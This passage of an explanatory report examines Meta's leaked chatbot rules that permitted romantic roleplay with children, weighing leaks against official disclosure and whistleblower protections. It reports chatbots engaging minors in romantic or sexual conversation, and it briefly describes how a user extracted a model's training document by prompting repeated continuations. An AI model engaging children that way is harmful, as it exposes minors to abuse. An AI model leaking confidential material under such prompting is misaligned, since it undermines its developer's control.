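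The settlement does not appear to cover chatbots. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the California Attorney General's official summary, lists daily time limits, a block on night-time use, age checks and restrictions on notifications, but contains nothing about AI characters or Meta AI. New Mexico did not join the settlement. Torrez told Gioino (*Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026) that he had hoped a national deal would include his state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors".

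The national settlement probably has no chatbot term because of what the states had sued over. Their October 2023 complaint concentrated on features that keep children scrolling. New Mexico's complaint was almost as old, but Torrez had fought to bring chatbot records into his case before the trial. An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps to the national settlement and will publish summaries, but will have no specific chatbot rule to check.

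Other states may still act. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). By then, Torrez was drafting a state law to extend protections for children to AI chatbots, including those from companies New Mexico has not sued.

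## What leaks can and cannot show about AI companies

The day after the Reuters report, the programmer Simon Willison linked to it on his blog and called it grim. He also wrote that internal rulebooks like Meta's are "some of the best documentation out there" of how to expect AI systems to behave. He could see why Meta had kept this one confidential, but he wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions.

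Willison is right that the Standards showed what Meta would accept from its chatbots more clearly than anything else in public. But they are weak evidence on three other things readers of the report wanted to know: what the chatbots did with children, how often they did it, and who at Meta had decided to allow it.

### Matching the evidence to the question

Outside tests are the best evidence of what a chatbot does. Anyone with an account can run one and others can repeat it, so the result does not depend on the company's confirmation. Meta dismissed *The Wall Street Journal*'s tests as manipulative, but it seems to find the method useful. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) relays a report that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to test rival chatbots.

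Such tests are more informative when the company has published its rules. In April 2025 TechCrunch found that ChatGPT would write erotica for accounts registered to minors. OpenAI called this a bug and pointed to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which restricted erotica to narrow contexts. Readers could check that answer against the document, which they could not do when Meta gave a similar answer about its own policies four months later.

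It is hardest to establish how often Meta's chatbots give harmful responses, because neither the *Journal*'s tests nor the red-teaming figures from the New Mexico trial reflect ordinary use. A random sample of real conversations, graded by people outside the company, would give a much better estimate. Only Meta holds those conversations, and no such study of its chatbots appears to be public.

Emails and meeting notes are the best source on who made a decision. The Standards listed the departments that had approved them, but only the messages in the New Mexico case connected Zuckerberg with the limits on romance and sex. Messages are a poor guide to the rules themselves, because an executive's opinion may never reach the people who write the rules.

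Even a genuine rulebook can mislead readers about what reviewers do. *Öcalan's isolation*, a 2021 decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, describes an exception that Facebook wrote in 2017. It let users discuss the prison conditions of people whom the company lists as dangerous. Staff failed to transfer the exception to a new review system in 2018, and for three years moderators could remove posts that it permitted. Anyone who had obtained the 2017 guidance in 2020 would have wrongly concluded that moderators were applying the exception.

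### The weaknesses of leaks

The source who leaks a document and the journalist who quotes from it decide how much of it the public sees. In December 2018 an employee gave *The New York Times* more than 1,400 pages of Facebook's moderation rulebooks. Benton Institute's *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* records that he feared the company had too much power and too little oversight. That is a respectable motive, but a source with that motive is unlikely to pick out the pages where the rules work well. Excerpts make the problem worse, because they may include an alarming passage but omit a nearby rule that limits it.

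Engadget's *Facebook's leaked moderation 'rulebook' is as confused as you'd think* (2018) noted that part of that 2018 rulebook was also out of date. Facebook (2018) admitted that an outdated training deck was in circulation, but said it had been removing the extremist group in question since April. This is only a partial defence, because moderators may have been working from the old slides.

Meta confirmed that the Standards were authentic. If it had refused to comment, readers would have had to rely on Reuters' reputation. A company that expects a leak to be very damaging therefore has some reason to say nothing, although a false denial would be risky if the document later came out in court.

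The most serious weakness of leaks is that they reveal nothing about companies where nobody leaks. No comparable rulebook on chatbots and children appears to have emerged from Google, Snap or Character.AI. The leak can't show whether Meta's rules were unusually permissive or Meta simply had an employee or contractor willing to risk leaking them.

### Do leaks make staff less frank?

Leaks may also do damage inside a company. Staff who expect to see their words in a newspaper may write less down and avoid raising hard cases. A safety team that cannot discuss awkward examples in writing will probably produce worse rules.

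There is some evidence of this at Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave thousands of internal documents to the *Journal* and to the authorities. Facebook then restricted access to some internal discussion groups about safety. In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that, after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers had begun to screen and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

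The best reply is that this objection applies much more to emails and research than to rulebooks. A large group of contractors cannot apply an unwritten rule consistently, so Meta would need something like the Standards however much it feared leaks. Lawsuits also expose internal messages, so staff would have reason to be careful even if nobody leaked.

In November 2018, Facebook began publishing minutes of the meetings in which staff debated changes to its rules for posts. Minutes prepared for the public are less candid than private notes, and reporters allowed into one of these meetings could not repeat what anyone said. But the worry that disclosure would make staff less frank is a weak argument for keeping finished rules secret.

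### Facebook's rules for posts, leaked and then published

In May 2017 *The Guardian* revealed the contents of more than 100 of Facebook's training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. *The Irish Times* also ran the investigation, under the title *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*. According to the *South China Morning Post*, users could then read only a brief, general version of the rules, while Facebook decided cases using a far more detailed internal document.

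Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, did not dispute the documents. She said the company kept some of its methods private to discourage people from finding "workarounds" (Segarra, 2017, *'We Get Things Wrong.'*).

Eleven months later the company published most of those details itself. Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, said it did so to help people understand where Facebook drew the line and to let experts give better feedback. She did not mention the leak. She told Lapowsky and Levy (2018), in *Here’s What Facebook Won’t Let You Post*, that the text ran to 27 pages and was almost all of the moderators' working document. Facebook held back some material on subjects such as terrorism.

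Facebook may have published its rules for reasons other than the leak. CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) links the two events and describes the leak as the start of a continuing debate about Facebook's decisions. But Zuckerberg had testified before Congress two weeks before Facebook published the rules, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused data on millions of Facebook users. Bateyko (2018), in *Week in Review*, noted that the release was widely seen as a response to that scandal. Bickert said she had wanted to publish the rules "for a long time", and in 2015 Facebook had already released more detail after women protested about the removal of breastfeeding photos.

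The leak probably made the decision easier, because people looking for workarounds could already read much of the material. But the timing suggests pressure from Congress mattered more. In 2025 Meta faced a leak of its chatbot rules and pressure from Congress at the same time, and more than a year later it does not appear to have published the rulebook.

### What AI companies disclose voluntarily

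OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. Like the Standards, it includes sample prompts with good and bad answers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which ChatGPT should avoid even non-explicit immersive romantic roleplay with them. Anyone can compare that with the limit Meta had set, without a source inside OpenAI. OpenAI has acknowledged that the public version of the Model Spec may not include every detail.

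Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a long constitution in January 2026 setting out the values and behaviour it wants from its models. An earlier version had become public two months before, after Richard Weiss, a user, noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 kept producing passages from what looked like a document about its own character. He asked several copies of the model to continue the text from the same opening, kept the wording that enough of them produced, and used it as the opening for the next passage.

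Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text was based on a real document used in training. She said such extractions were not always accurate, but most of this one was faithful. Her confirmation mattered even more than Meta's had, because a language model can invent a convincing document. Anthropic already intended to publish a full version, so the extraction may have affected only the timing of publication.

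The same method would probably not have worked on the Standards, because reviewers used them to judge a chatbot's answers, and a model can be trained on those judgments without ever seeing the rules.

Meta describes its protections for teenagers in general terms. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) wrote that Meta's AIs should not give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film suitable for ages 13 and over. In April 2026, after an agreement with the American film industry's trade body, Meta added that its moderation systems were "not the same as a movie ratings board". The film comparison is a poor guide to the question raised by the leak, since many films for that age group contain a romance. Mosseri and Wang also wrote that teenagers could use only AI characters focused on subjects such as education and sports, not romance, but this gives a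 reviewer no guidance on what to do when a teenager flirts with Meta AI.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents can now see the topics their children raise in the app, as Meta had promised, but not the conversations. Parents can use this to learn about their own child, but not about the rules Meta sets for its chatbots.

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their large general-purpose models (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The index awards points for disclosing information, so a company with bad rules can score well. It also assesses one flagship model per company. Meta submitted a report on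 its Llama 4 model (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), and a high score for that model would reveal little about the rules for Meta's AI characters.

Official disclosure can also be misleading or hard to find. Meta regularly reports how common violations of its rules for posts are. In its August 2026 judgment, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found these reports insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that the reports measure Meta's compliance against its own ability to detect problems. If he is right, the figures omit harm that Meta fails to detect.

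The court also found that Meta's home page had no direct link to the Transparency Center, where the company keeps the reports. In the app, users had to go through the menu and the help section to reach them. Chief Judge Biedscheid concluded that Meta's inadequate disclosures about risk were a significant cause of the public nuisance. He ordered the company to show users in New Mexico a banner linking to the Transparency Center and its safety pages, at least weekly for those under 18 and monthly for adults. But the reports cover users' posts, and the order does not require Meta to publish its content standards for chatbots.

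### Would published rules have exposed the passages on children?

How much parents would have learned from published rules depends on what Meta included. According to Meta, the leaked passages on romance with minors were examples and notes separate from its policies. If Meta had published only the policies, parents would have read that it prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, and would probably have assumed, wrongly, that this also ruled out romance.

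Facebook's experience suggests this danger is real. Bickert said in 2018 that the public rules "closely mirror" the internal ones, yet the exception that Facebook lost for three years had never appeared in the public rules. In the same case, the Oversight Board found that moderators also had an unpublished definition of what counts as a call to support a dangerous group. The Board accepted that some users might exploit full disclosure but noted that public rules let users point out the company's mistakes.

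If Meta had been required to publish the working document with its samples, someone would almost certainly have removed the passages first, including the sample answer to a shirtless eight-year-old. The public would never have learned that Meta once found that answer acceptable, but reviewers would have stopped working from it, which matters more. The rules Facebook published in 2018 were detailed enough to cover how an adult in a video may handle a baby, so publishing rules at this level of detail is feasible.

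Even published policies without samples would have helped somewhat. Testers could have compared the *Journal*'s romantic conversations with a written rule and asked Meta whether the rule covered them. Meta would have found it harder to stay vague about romance.

### The risks to an employee who leaks

Whoever leaked the Standards had good reason to stay anonymous. Technology companies make staff and contractors sign confidentiality agreements. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. The following month, it used former executive Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance agreement to obtain an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting her critical memoir.

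American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report to the authorities or to their own managers. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court whose territory includes California ruled against two Boeing auditors who lost their jobs after speaking to a newspaper. The law they relied on protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, and the court held that it does not cover disclosures to the press. The table shows how three more recent or broader measures would apply to a document like the Standards.

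| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover a child-safety rulebook? | Does it protect disclosure to a journalist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Almost certainly not | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Only if the employee reasonably believes that the rules breach EU law | Yes, under certain conditions |
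| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Possibly | No |

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It protects employees whose work involves assessing those risks, so it would not help a contractor who rates chatbot answers. California's general whistleblower law covers reports to a public agency of any suspected breach of the law. But the state's October 2025 companion chatbot law targets sexually explicit material and would not clearly forbid a romantic scene that stops short of sex.

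The EU directive is the most useful of the three to someone who wants to go to the press. It protects people who go public after reporting to an authority that failed to act in time, usually within three months. It also protects them if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority would retaliate or hide evidence. An employee who had the Standards could argue that the rules breached consumer law or the AI Act's ban on systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities, though the second argument would require evidence of significant harm. These protections are available to Meta's staff in Dublin but not in California.

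Senators Hawley and Schatz are among the sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the bill would protect people who report violations of the law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. A rulebook that permits chatbot romance with children might count as such a failure.

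According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill covers contractors as well as employees, and both would need only to act in good faith, without having to prove that anyone broke the law. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers. Twenty-two groups have backed it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the bill was referred to a committee in May 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

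Even if the bill passes, an employee in the position of Reuters' source would have to choose between legal protection and informing the public. A regulator or senator who received the rulebook could act on it but might never publish it. Hawley's subcommittee, for example, has so far not published the documents that Meta gave it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that recent AI laws and voluntary commitments also increasingly have companies disclose information in private. Haugen avoided the choice in 2021 by going to both the authorities and a reporter, but this only reduced her legal risk.
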